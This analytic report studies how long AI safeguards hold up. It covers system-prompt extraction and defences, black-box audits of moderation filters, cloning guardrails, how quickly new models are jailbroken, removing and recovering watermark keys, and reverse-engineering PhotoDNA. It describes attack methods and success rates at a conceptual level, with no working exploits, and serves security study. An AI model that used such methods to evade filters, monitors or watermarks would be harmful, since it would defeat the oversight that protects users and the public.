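The researchers also ran tests with prompts they knew, in which consistency closely tracked similarity to the true text. But when Opus 4.5 reached a consistency of 0.70, just enough to count as a success, its similarity to the real prompt was only 0.58. The tests also cannot show what score a model would get if it had no prompt to reveal.

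### Telling a model not to reveal its prompt

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on four models, using known prompts. Without any defence, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original. A plain instruction not to share the prompt lowered this by 6.0%, to 0.676, although similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction, which described the known extraction techniques and told the model how to respond, lowered the average to 0.587. The 18.4% reduction the paper reports is this drop in similarity, not a drop in the number of prompts leaked.

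Even 0.587 may overstate the leakage. The test prompts were generic, with a model's name, a few principles and a list of common refusals. Someone who had never queried the model could have written a fairly similar prompt. The researchers report no score for such a guess, so we cannot tell how much of the similarity came from extraction.

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found that adding a simple safety instruction worked far better on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Their three attacks recovered between 29% and 99% of unprotected prompts from these models, depending on the attack and the collection of prompts. With the instruction added, they recovered 0% in every test. The instruction was much less effective on Google's smaller Gemma 2, where the attacks still recovered between 65% and 75% of prompts.

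The Gemma figures warrant some caution. For each collection, the paper reports identical success rates for all three attacks once the instruction is in place, and the other two open models show the same pattern. Such matches would be unlikely if the researchers had measured each attack separately.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured success differently. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was at least 0.9. None of the four models in the January 2026 test averaged that high even without a defence, so most of the attacks on them would have counted as failures if the two similarity scales are comparable. The 2025 attacks were also fixed, while the 2026 agent could change its approach. A plain instruction may therefore stop a model from reciting its prompt but not from describing the general idea. An attacker could then learn that a rule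 exists, but not an exact threshold or a code name.

Training can make a model better at guarding a short secret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1 on two versions of a test that requires it to protect a password. If 0.99 means that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting the password within 69 attempts.

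### Longer prompts and misleading scores

Most of these experiments used much shorter prompts than a large commercial product does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested GPT-4o with 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A standard attack did worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and when the attacker could see only the model's final answer and not its intermediate work. The researchers' improved attack recovered 31% of the prompts' key terms on average, compared with 20% for the best older method.

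This seems to conflict with the Claude prompts of 2026, which were far longer and still leaked within hours. But the people who extracted those prompts were experienced, could keep changing their approach, and were attacking newer models than GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also show that similarity scores can be badly misleading. In one example, they took an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them, and changed it so that the agent must refuse to do each of these things. The altered version scored between 84 and 97 out of 100 for similarity to the original on three common measures, because nearly all the words were the same. A version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored between 25 and 87 on the same measures. This is a serious weakness when the text is a safeguard, because the main thing anyone would want to learn from it is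 what it allows and what it refuses.

### Auditing filters from outside

A classifier has no prompt for outsiders to extract, so researchers study its decisions instead. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that websites use to screen comments. An earlier audit, *Watching the Watchers* (2024), examined four cloud moderation services. Both audits needed only black-box access.

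Hartmann and colleagues sent the services more than five million queries, using collections of text already labeled as hateful or harmless. Each collection was half hateful and half harmless. The table gives the results for two of them, one of long comments that were either openly hateful or harmless, and one focused on implied stereotypes.

| Service | Open: harmless text flagged | Open: hateful text missed | Implied: harmless text flagged | Implied: hateful text missed |
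|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (from Google's sister company Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more hateful text when the hatred was only implied. Google's service missed the smallest share of openly hateful text, but it flagged more than half of the harmless comments. In another collection, with 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400.

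The researchers looked for the cause by changing only the group named in neutral sentences. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a service's score. They concluded that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The audit recovered the filters' error rates and part of how they behaved, but not their code or full rules.

These error rates do not directly show how the services would perform on a real website, where most comments are harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 comments were hateful, Amazon's service, at its error rates for openly hateful text, would catch 92 of them but also flag about 743 harmless comments. Roughly eight out of nine flagged comments would be false positives, even though Amazon's service was the most accurate of the five on that collection.

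### Copying a filter

Yang and colleagues, who identified open-source filters from their refusals, say that a fully proprietary filter would be harder to identify. An attacker could try to imitate it instead. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the filtering of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in access fees. They reported an agreement score above 0.92 on multiple-choice questions about values.

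High agreement between a filter and its copy can mean very little if the filter rarely blocks anything. If a filter blocks 100 of 10,000 requests, a "copy" that blocks nothing agrees with it on the other 9,900, or 99%, even though it misses every request the filter blocks. The table compares this copy with one that blocks 1% of requests at random and one that blocks 80 of the requests the filter blocks and 120 that it allows.

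| Copy | Agreement on all 10,000 requests | Share of the filter's 100 blocks it reproduces | Agreement on an equal mix of blocked and allowed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 99.0% | 0% | 50% |
| Blocks 1% at random | 98.0% | about 1% | 50% |
| Blocks 80 right, 120 wrong | 98.6% | 80% | 89% |

The copy that blocks nothing agrees with the original filter most often on ordinary traffic. Testing on equal numbers of blocked and allowed requests shows that it fails to copy the filter, as does reporting accuracy separately for each group.

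Even a score of 89% on an equal mix could overstate how useful the third copy is to an attacker. Most requests are easy to classify, and an attacker gains little from a copy that gets those right but guesses on borderline cases. Agreement on questions about values is an even less direct measure of what an attacker wants to know, which is whether the filter would block a particular request.

### Rate limits, bans and changing filters

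The finding that prompt extraction needs few attempts is the most likely to hold for a live product. At one query a second, the 105 queries in the 2023 attack would take less than two minutes, and a developer who banned accounts after 500 suspicious messages would act too late to stop it. The exact success rates are much less likely to carry over, because the models have changed and the test prompts were short.

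Large audits are harder to repeat on a chatbot. If each account had the same limit of 500 messages, someone sending five million queries would need 10,000 accounts. Hartmann and colleagues could send that many because they were testing services designed for bulk use. Two of the five were free, and Microsoft's cost $0.40 per thousand requests. Even so, because of rate limits, one part of the analysis took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft's service. These services also returned numerical scores, which contain much more information than a chatbot's refusal.

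An audit can stay accurate for a while. Hartmann and colleagues ran two of their three experiments in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. But developers can change a filter at any time. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its biology rules within weeks.

Repeated testing can reveal changes in content moderation without access to the rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks how often models refuse to discuss 421 social topics, using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages. The system detected differences in refusals between models and over time. It less reliably detects answers that omit information without openly refusing.

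Changing a filter should make a stolen copy less useful, but how quickly this happens depends on how much of its old behaviour the filter keeps. Yao and colleagues recommend changing the rules over time and monitoring for suspicious patterns of requests, but they did not test either defence. A developer could test rule changes by training a copy on a filter's decisions from June and comparing the copy's decisions with the filter's in August.

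## How long new safeguards last against jailbreaks

Someone who has copied a filter still has to get past the original. Several groups have timed how long this takes on new models, and their results for the same model range from success in a few hours to failure after about a thousand hours. The groups often measured different things. Some counted hours of expert work, and others counted days since release. Some stopped timing at the first narrow jailbreak, while others waited for a universal one.

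### Several clocks for one model

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had several teams attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version. According to Anthropic, its testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. The model sometimes carried out several harmful steps in a row, but the testers could not reliably get it to finish a whole task.

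Most of the other teams attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with nearly the same safeguards. Participants in a public competition with rewards had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours. They found two narrow jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks, and no universal one. Trajectory Labs, a firm that already had a way to make an earlier version exploit a flaw in Firefox, needed five days to adapt that method to the launch safeguards.

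| Testers | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two more days | Some harmful steps in longer jobs, but no reliable way to finish one |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success in getting the model to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier technique | One Firefox exploit |
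| Trajectory Labs | About five days looking for a universal jailbreak | None found |
| Public competition | About 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |

Fable 5's safeguards had not failed by the last row's criterion, but by the first row's they failed before the public could use the model, because the system card already included the Institute's result on release day.

How many days a safeguard lasts also depends on how many people are trying to break it. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, but 125 people could do it in one eight-hour day. A jailbreak that takes hundreds of hours to find could therefore appear within days of a popular model's release.

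The hours of testing vary in quality. The competition's figures imply an average of one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably small changes to the previous one. Participants could not automate much of their work, and after a block they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation. The Institute's specialists, who worked under different conditions, warned that even their times for Fable 5 were not comparable with those from their tests of other models, because they had little time and were still adapting their methods to longer jobs.

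Anthropic made a fairer comparison between models by using the same automated attacker on each. With the ordinary safeguards on, the attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks using Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% using Opus 4.8. With Fable 5, it completed 5%. The new safeguards were therefore much stronger against that attacker, but the test did not measure how long they would last.

### The Institute's timings

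The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of testing, in which the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it attacked. It also compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in its press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

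The 10 minutes and the seven hours partly measure different tasks. The tester who broke the older model in 10 minutes found and applied an attack that was already public, whereas the newer model required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If the newer attack became public before the developer fixed the flaw, the next person might also need only minutes. The newer model is still a real improvement, because it no longer fell to an attack that anyone could look up. The Institute also expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

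The Institute does not state how much inside access its testers had in this comparison. In separate work on OpenAI's biology safeguards, they had extensive access of a kind few criminals would have. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately.

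Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* and says the Institute is working on better ones. Attack time still helps explain why public reports conflict. A company may describe a model as very hard to jailbreak the same day someone posts a shocking answer from it online, and both reports can be accurate if they concern different subjects. The Institute's other comparisons show how large such differences can be.

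| What differed | Time to a universal jailbreak in the weaker case | Time in the stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject, within one model | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
| Access to the model's weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

In 2026 the Institute's testers were still jailbreaking new models within hours, at least in cybersecurity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the testers had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described several rounds of testing in which the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired the safeguards. The testers found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, and jailbreaking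 did not seem to weaken the model's hacking ability.

The testers of GPT-5.6 could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that enforced it. They could also see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block every jailbreak the testers reported before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours was for biology safeguards, so these results neither continue nor reverse it. Developers have had longer to work on biology safeguards, and cybersecurity is harder to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

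OpenAI has published a refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, instead of the time needed to jailbreak it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous family. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which should stop old attacks from working again unnoticed. Neither measure shows how long a skilled team would need to find a new jailbreak.

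### Anthropic's published method

If secrecy were a classifier's main protection, attackers should break it quickly once its method is published. Anthropic provided a partial test in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack its constitutional classifiers, whose method it had already published. That method resembles the one behind Fable 5's biology classifier.

The AI Security Institute later reported that people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers, with only one fully successful attack. That is a long time for a defence whose general design was public. The result would be more informative if it could be compared with that of an equally strong classifier whose method Anthropic had kept secret. Attackers also lacked the trained classifier, so they could not test guesses on their own computers, as people had done with NeuralHash and the Stable Diffusion filter.

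Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on the same approach. The first stage monitors patterns inside the model as it runs and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic described both stages in the system card, so Fable 5's results are for safeguards whose general design was public.

The difference between no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours with the new safeguards and one in 3,700 hours with the old ones could easily be luck. If the new safeguards were exactly as strong as the old ones, and universal jailbreaks turned up at random about once in 3,700 hours, a 1,000-hour competition would find none about 76% of the time. The organisers would need about 11,000 hours to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. The comparison is weaker still because the attackers and tasks also differed.

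Hours of human effort do not predict how long a classifier will survive an automated search like the one the AI Security Institute lists under February 2026 in *Updates on AISI's work*.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic predicted that its classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It released the model on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was discussing a bypass with the White House by phone.

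Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model, and that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the White House. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

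An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The source said officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., between three and four days after its release.

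Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government was concerned that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said the government singled out Anthropic because other companies' models did not reach the level of capability that Mythos had set.

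The Institute's tests give this concern some support. Its testers had taken about two days to extend a jailbreak for single questions into one that sometimes worked for longer tasks. An official who heard about a narrow bypass on Thursday could reasonably worry about what somebody might do with it by Saturday. The government also had to judge a new report within hours, and waiting could have been dangerous if the report was as serious as Amazon suggested.

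In response to Amazon's report on the bypass, Anthropic later had eight other models attempt the report's one exploit demonstration, and said that all eight succeeded. The models included its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. As far as the report showed, then, blocking Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get from other models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and she argued that defenders need models to answer them. Kahn (2026) reports that she thought the jailbreak was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

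Breaking into a network is a crime unless the owner has agreed to it, and the text of a request may not show whether they have. Anthropic planned to block the riskier kinds of this security work in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it trusted. Getting the model to answer a request that an ordinary security engineer might make could therefore count as a successful bypass.

Anthropic and Moussouris assessed the harm in the answers that Amazon had obtained, and their evidence on that point is strong. But the government was also worried about what else an easy bypass might reach in a model this capable. Testing whether weaker models give the same few answers cannot settle that. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which scores ease of use separately from the ability gained.

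### The repair and its price

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might reveal something, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

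The new classifier mostly inconvenienced programmers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a rate. Suppose that people send a million such requests, that 100 of them use Amazon's technique, and that the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the 100 but also block about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each one it was meant to stop. That may be justified to stop a serious attack, but it is harder to justify if the blocked answers are available from weaker models.

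The 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise. Such a figure may be a poor guide to how safeguards handle other attacks, as OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows. Before launch, the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found got through the full safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after repairs. The UK Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

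Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, keeps most of Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions but allows some searching for software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get similar help. The change fits Anthropic's view that the June finding was minor. It is less clear whether the government came to share that view, since it had approved Fable 5's return only after Anthropic blocked the technique.

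### Secrecy or strength

In a single model, the Institute's testers needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology and ten minutes for another subject. The developer presumably kept its rules on both subjects about equally private, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the thirty-fold difference. A better explanation is that developers put more effort into safeguards for biology. They have built extra monitoring specifically for it, and they can be stricter there because fewer harmless requests resemble the dangerous ones.

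In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, experts who kept attacking the model's biology safeguards got past its trained refusals, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the severe jailbreaks it had verified from these tests. Greater intelligence in the model seems to matter much less than this extra layer. When the Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

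Differences between developers are also hard to attribute to secrecy. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test in which the research nonprofit ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

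| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every subject, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |

Every weakness that FAR.AI found was of a known type with a publicly described defence. The developers of the two weaker models could have read about these defences, and whatever they kept secret about their own safeguards did not make up for the weaknesses. The dollar figures assume an attacker making little effort with FAR.AI's tools. An expert could probably do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

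The Institute broke an open-weight model in 20 minutes and a well-defended closed model in five hours. Much of that difference comes from the developer losing control of the model rather than from losing secrecy, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or run it without the filters, and the developer can't intervene. A developer that published the rules of a closed model would keep that control.

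For GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK testers, who had an inside view, often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI found none and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000. The inside view could account for much of this gap, but so could other differences between the tests. The UK testers were specialists who could adapt their attacks as they went, and before FAR.AI published its results, OpenAI had tried to fix the jailbreaks the UK testers reported.

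OpenAI believes that inside knowledge helps testers, and it almost certainly does to some extent. If it made them ten times faster, a jailbreak that took an informed expert seven hours would take an equally skilled outsider seventy. Ten such outsiders could put in those hours in one working day. Secrecy that slowed attackers tenfold could therefore stop a lone amateur, but it would only briefly delay a well-staffed team.

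OpenAI also gave the UK testers several kinds of information at once, and nobody has published a test of which helped most. If a policy's wording leaked, it could stay useful until OpenAI rewrote it, but OpenAI can still keep the classifiers' live labels from the public.

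## Secrets that lasted longer, including watermark keys

Microsoft introduced PhotoDNA, a system that recognises known images of child sexual abuse, in 2009, and no copy of it reached the public until 2021. By comparison, Claude's system prompts now stay secret for a few hours. The keys behind AI watermarks may also stay secret for a long time, but they are much newer. Google began watermarking images in 2023, and Anthropic began watermarking text in 2026.

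### How a watermark key works

Suppose the key to a chatbot's text watermark is the number 4. When several words would work equally well, the chatbot adds the key, the length of the previous word and the length of each candidate, and favours candidates with an even total. After "the morning was cold and", it favours "windy" (4 + 3 + 5 = 12) over "grey" (4 + 3 + 4 = 11). After "the afternoon turned", it favours "grey" (4 + 6 + 4 = 14) over "windy" (4 + 6 + 5 = 15). Neither word becomes much more common overall, and readers don't notice the watermark.

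Someone with the key can repeat the sums for a whole text and count the even totals. In ordinary writing, about half should be even. Luck would produce 75 or more even totals out of 100 only about once in 3.5 million texts. It would produce 15 or more out of 20, the same proportion, about once in 50 texts, so watermarks are unreliable in short passages.

The toy key would be easy to guess, since it only matters whether the key is odd or even, and anyone who knew the rule could try both. Real systems have far too many possible keys for that. Google's method, SynthID-Text, is also more elaborate. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it gives the candidate words several scores that depend on the key and has the words compete in rounds.

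A watermark works only where more than one continuation is acceptable. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one right continuation, so the key cannot affect the output. Code and factual passages therefore contain less of the watermark than essays do.

### Learning the method, finding the key, removing the mark

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that publishing the method should do little harm if the key is good, but publication does help attackers somewhat. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who reads a watermark's published design before choosing an attack. If the pattern is hard to learn, the attacker rewords the text to erase it, and if the pattern survives rewording, the attacker learns it and copies it onto text the model never wrote. Every existing watermark they compared failed against this attacker. Their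 own design lost about half its signal, compared with two thirds for the best of the others.

Such a loss matters less in a longer text. The signal here is the number of favoured words above the expected half. If the 100-word example loses two thirds of its signal, about 58 favoured words remain, and ordinary text would reach that count about one time in 15. After the same loss, a text ten times as long would still have about 583 favoured words out of 1,000, and ordinary text would reach that count only about once in ten million times.

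Finding the key does more damage, because whoever has it can check any text for the mark and forge the mark. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to estimate the secret key of one published research watermark from only a few samples of marked text. Having an enormous number of possible keys doesn't protect a watermark if the output contains enough information to work out the right one. Neither Google nor Anthropic uses that watermark.

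An attacker who only wants to remove the watermark doesn't need the key. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, points out that another model can remove Claude's watermark by rephrasing the text. But the attacker can't tell which words carry the watermark, so the other model has to change many words and may make the text worse.

### SynthID and the claim of April 2026

Google DeepMind announced SynthID in August 2023, at first for images only. One neural network adds a faint pattern to a finished picture and another checks for it. Google published the text method, with code, in October 2024. The general design of the image system stayed unpublished until Google described it a year later, a little over two years after the announcement. Google has not released the networks.

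In the spring of 2026, a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered the image version. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026) reported the claim in The Verge. The developer had no inside access and said he had needed only 200 images made with Gemini, some signal processing and a lot of free time. He did not say how many hours the work took or what it cost. He claimed he could strip the mark from pictures or add it to others, but conceded that he had not managed to delete it entirely and had at best confused the detector enough that it failed to find the mark.

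A Google spokesperson replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". That doesn't rule out that he had found part of the pattern. Weatherbed had not tried the tool and could not vouch for it. PPC Land gives a very different figure for the number of images, roughly 123,000, and notes that the developer measured the results himself and nobody had independently replicated them. His published work is best treated as an unconfirmed partial recovery.

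There is stronger evidence that people can remove the mark without learning any secret. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that eight of nine removal methods defeated SynthID on all 20 Google-made pictures tested, according to Gemini's own checker. With so few pictures, the true success rate of any one of those eight methods could still be as low as about 86%. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes an attack that required no knowledge of how the watermarks worked and succeeded more than half the time on several of them, including SynthID. Neither test included Aloshdenny's tool.

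The watermark still catches people who don't try to remove it. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that in July 2026 the watermark exposed a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell, even though people had shared screenshots of it on several platforms.

If outsiders did recover the pattern, Google would have trouble replacing it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that Google can update its detector at any time, but that changing the network that adds the mark is much harder. Pictures already in circulation carry the old pattern, which Google has to keep recognising. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. Gowal and colleagues consider the system safest when the company keeps the detector, the marking network and the keys to itself.

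Google has nevertheless partly opened the detector to the public, and people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026. The check helps journalists examine suspicious pictures, but it also shows attackers clearly whether their last attempt removed the mark, which is the feedback that helps them most. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries the detector accepts.

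### Claude's text watermark

For a short period, people knew that Anthropic's watermark was coming but not how it would work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported on 12 August 2026 that new Claude models would embed "imperceptible" patterns in their text. An article from the United Nations University offered a clearly labelled guess, based on published research, that a key would consistently nudge Claude towards a "green list" of words.

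Anthropic explained the method on 14 August. The guess was right about the key and the near-equal choices, but Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text does not keep pushing the model towards the same words. Anthropic still described the watermark as a feature of future models, so the method was public before any model used it.

Nobody is known to have recovered the watermark key, but the first models to launch with the watermark are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how long the key will last. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, news organisations and independent researchers, and for companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the mark undetectable, according to the same page.

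| Watermark | Method published | Has anyone outside recovered the key or pattern? | Removal without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID, images | October 2025, by Google | Partial recovery claimed in spring 2026, unconfirmed | Worked in independent tests |
| SynthID, text | October 2024, by Google | No known case | Paraphrasing and translation weaken it substantially |
| Claude, text | August 2026, by Anthropic | No known case | A complete rewrite removes it, according to Anthropic |

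Even when a watermarking method is public, it may be unclear whether a product uses it. In August 2026 the developer of a small European game asked on Google's forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* They had found a statement covering the Gemini app and website but nothing definitive about the API, through which programmers access Gemini. Google had published its text watermarking method almost two years earlier, but someone without the key still could not tell from the text whether it was watermarked.

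### PhotoDNA, 2009 to 2021

PhotoDNA reduces a picture to 144 numbers, which services such as Gmail, Facebook and Reddit compare with the numbers for known illegal images. More than 150 organisations were using it by 2023. Like Apple's NeuralHash, PhotoDNA gives similar pictures similar values. It is not an AI safeguard, because it uses ordinary image processing instead of a neural network, but it is included here for comparison.

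*Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, describes how tightly PhotoDNA's owners controlled it. Organisations had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the software from Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse images in the United States. Customers of Microsoft's cloud version also accepted limits on who could see the scan results. People who uploaded photos never saw the 144 numbers that PhotoDNA computed for each one.

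According to OSnews, Neal Krawetz, a specialist in photo forensics, reverse-engineered PhotoDNA because NCMEC refused to countersign the agreement it wanted him to sign. He published a description in September 2021. Athalye writes in *Inverting PhotoDNA* that a compiled copy of the software had leaked around August, when programmers were producing NeuralHash collisions.

Research followed quickly once people could run the software. By November 2021, Prokos and colleagues had altered some pictures to match the numbers of unrelated pictures, and others so that they no longer matched their own original numbers. Athalye trained a neural network to turn the numbers back into rough pictures with recognisable faces and body shapes, although Microsoft had said that nobody could recreate an image this way.

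In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published what they call the first mathematical description of PhotoDNA, in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. Their version produced identical outputs on a large set of test images. Their attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop and nearly always worked, whereas earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version in use. The secret therefore lasted about twelve years if Krawetz's description counts as the first correct account, and about seventeen if only the full mathematics does.

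A programmer called ArcaneNibble then rebuilt the whole algorithm from the leaked software in about two days and published the code, citing the speed as further proof that security through obscurity never works. PhotoDNA's algorithm had nevertheless stayed secret for twelve years, though the quick rebuild suggests that this was not because its design was hard to work out. Facebook's PDQ, a similar system, has a public specification, yet Prokos and colleagues found it somewhat more resistant than PhotoDNA to their matching attack.

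More than four years passed between the leak and the full mathematical description, which fits this explanation less well. The algorithm may have been harder to understand than the two days suggest, especially since ArcaneNibble knew from the start that other people had succeeded. But lack of interest probably explains more of the delay. Athalye thought few people had studied PhotoDNA because it was closed. Work that might help someone hide abuse images is also unattractive to publish, and Prokos and colleagues kept their own attack code private.

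Limited access also kept outsiders from checking how accurate PhotoDNA was. A 2023 European Commission report put false matches at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and found no explanation there of how he got it. When they tested the leaked software on unaltered pictures, two different pictures matched after about 25,000 pictures at the loosest threshold and about 130,000 at the strictest. If the official figure meant one false match per 50 billion comparisons, the roughly 300 million possible comparisons among 25,000 pictures should have produced a match less than 1% of the time.

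### What the long-lived secrets have in common

The small number of holders could explain why the watermark keys stayed secret. It explains PhotoDNA's secrecy less well, since dozens of companies had access to the software or the service. Those companies had signed agreements, but they also wanted the system to keep working and had nothing to gain from a leak. Copilot's blocked words, by contrast, were distributed to programmers who were annoyed by them.

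How long a secret lasts seems to depend more on what outsiders can observe. Before 2021, an outsider probing PhotoDNA could upload pictures but got no numbers back, and testing it with illegal images would have been a serious crime. By contrast, every SynthID picture contains the watermark pattern, and anyone can generate more. This probably helps explain why the most prominent claim to have recovered part of a commercial watermark concerns pictures. Text reveals less to an analyst because each word depends on the key, the preceding words and the model's own probabilities all at once.

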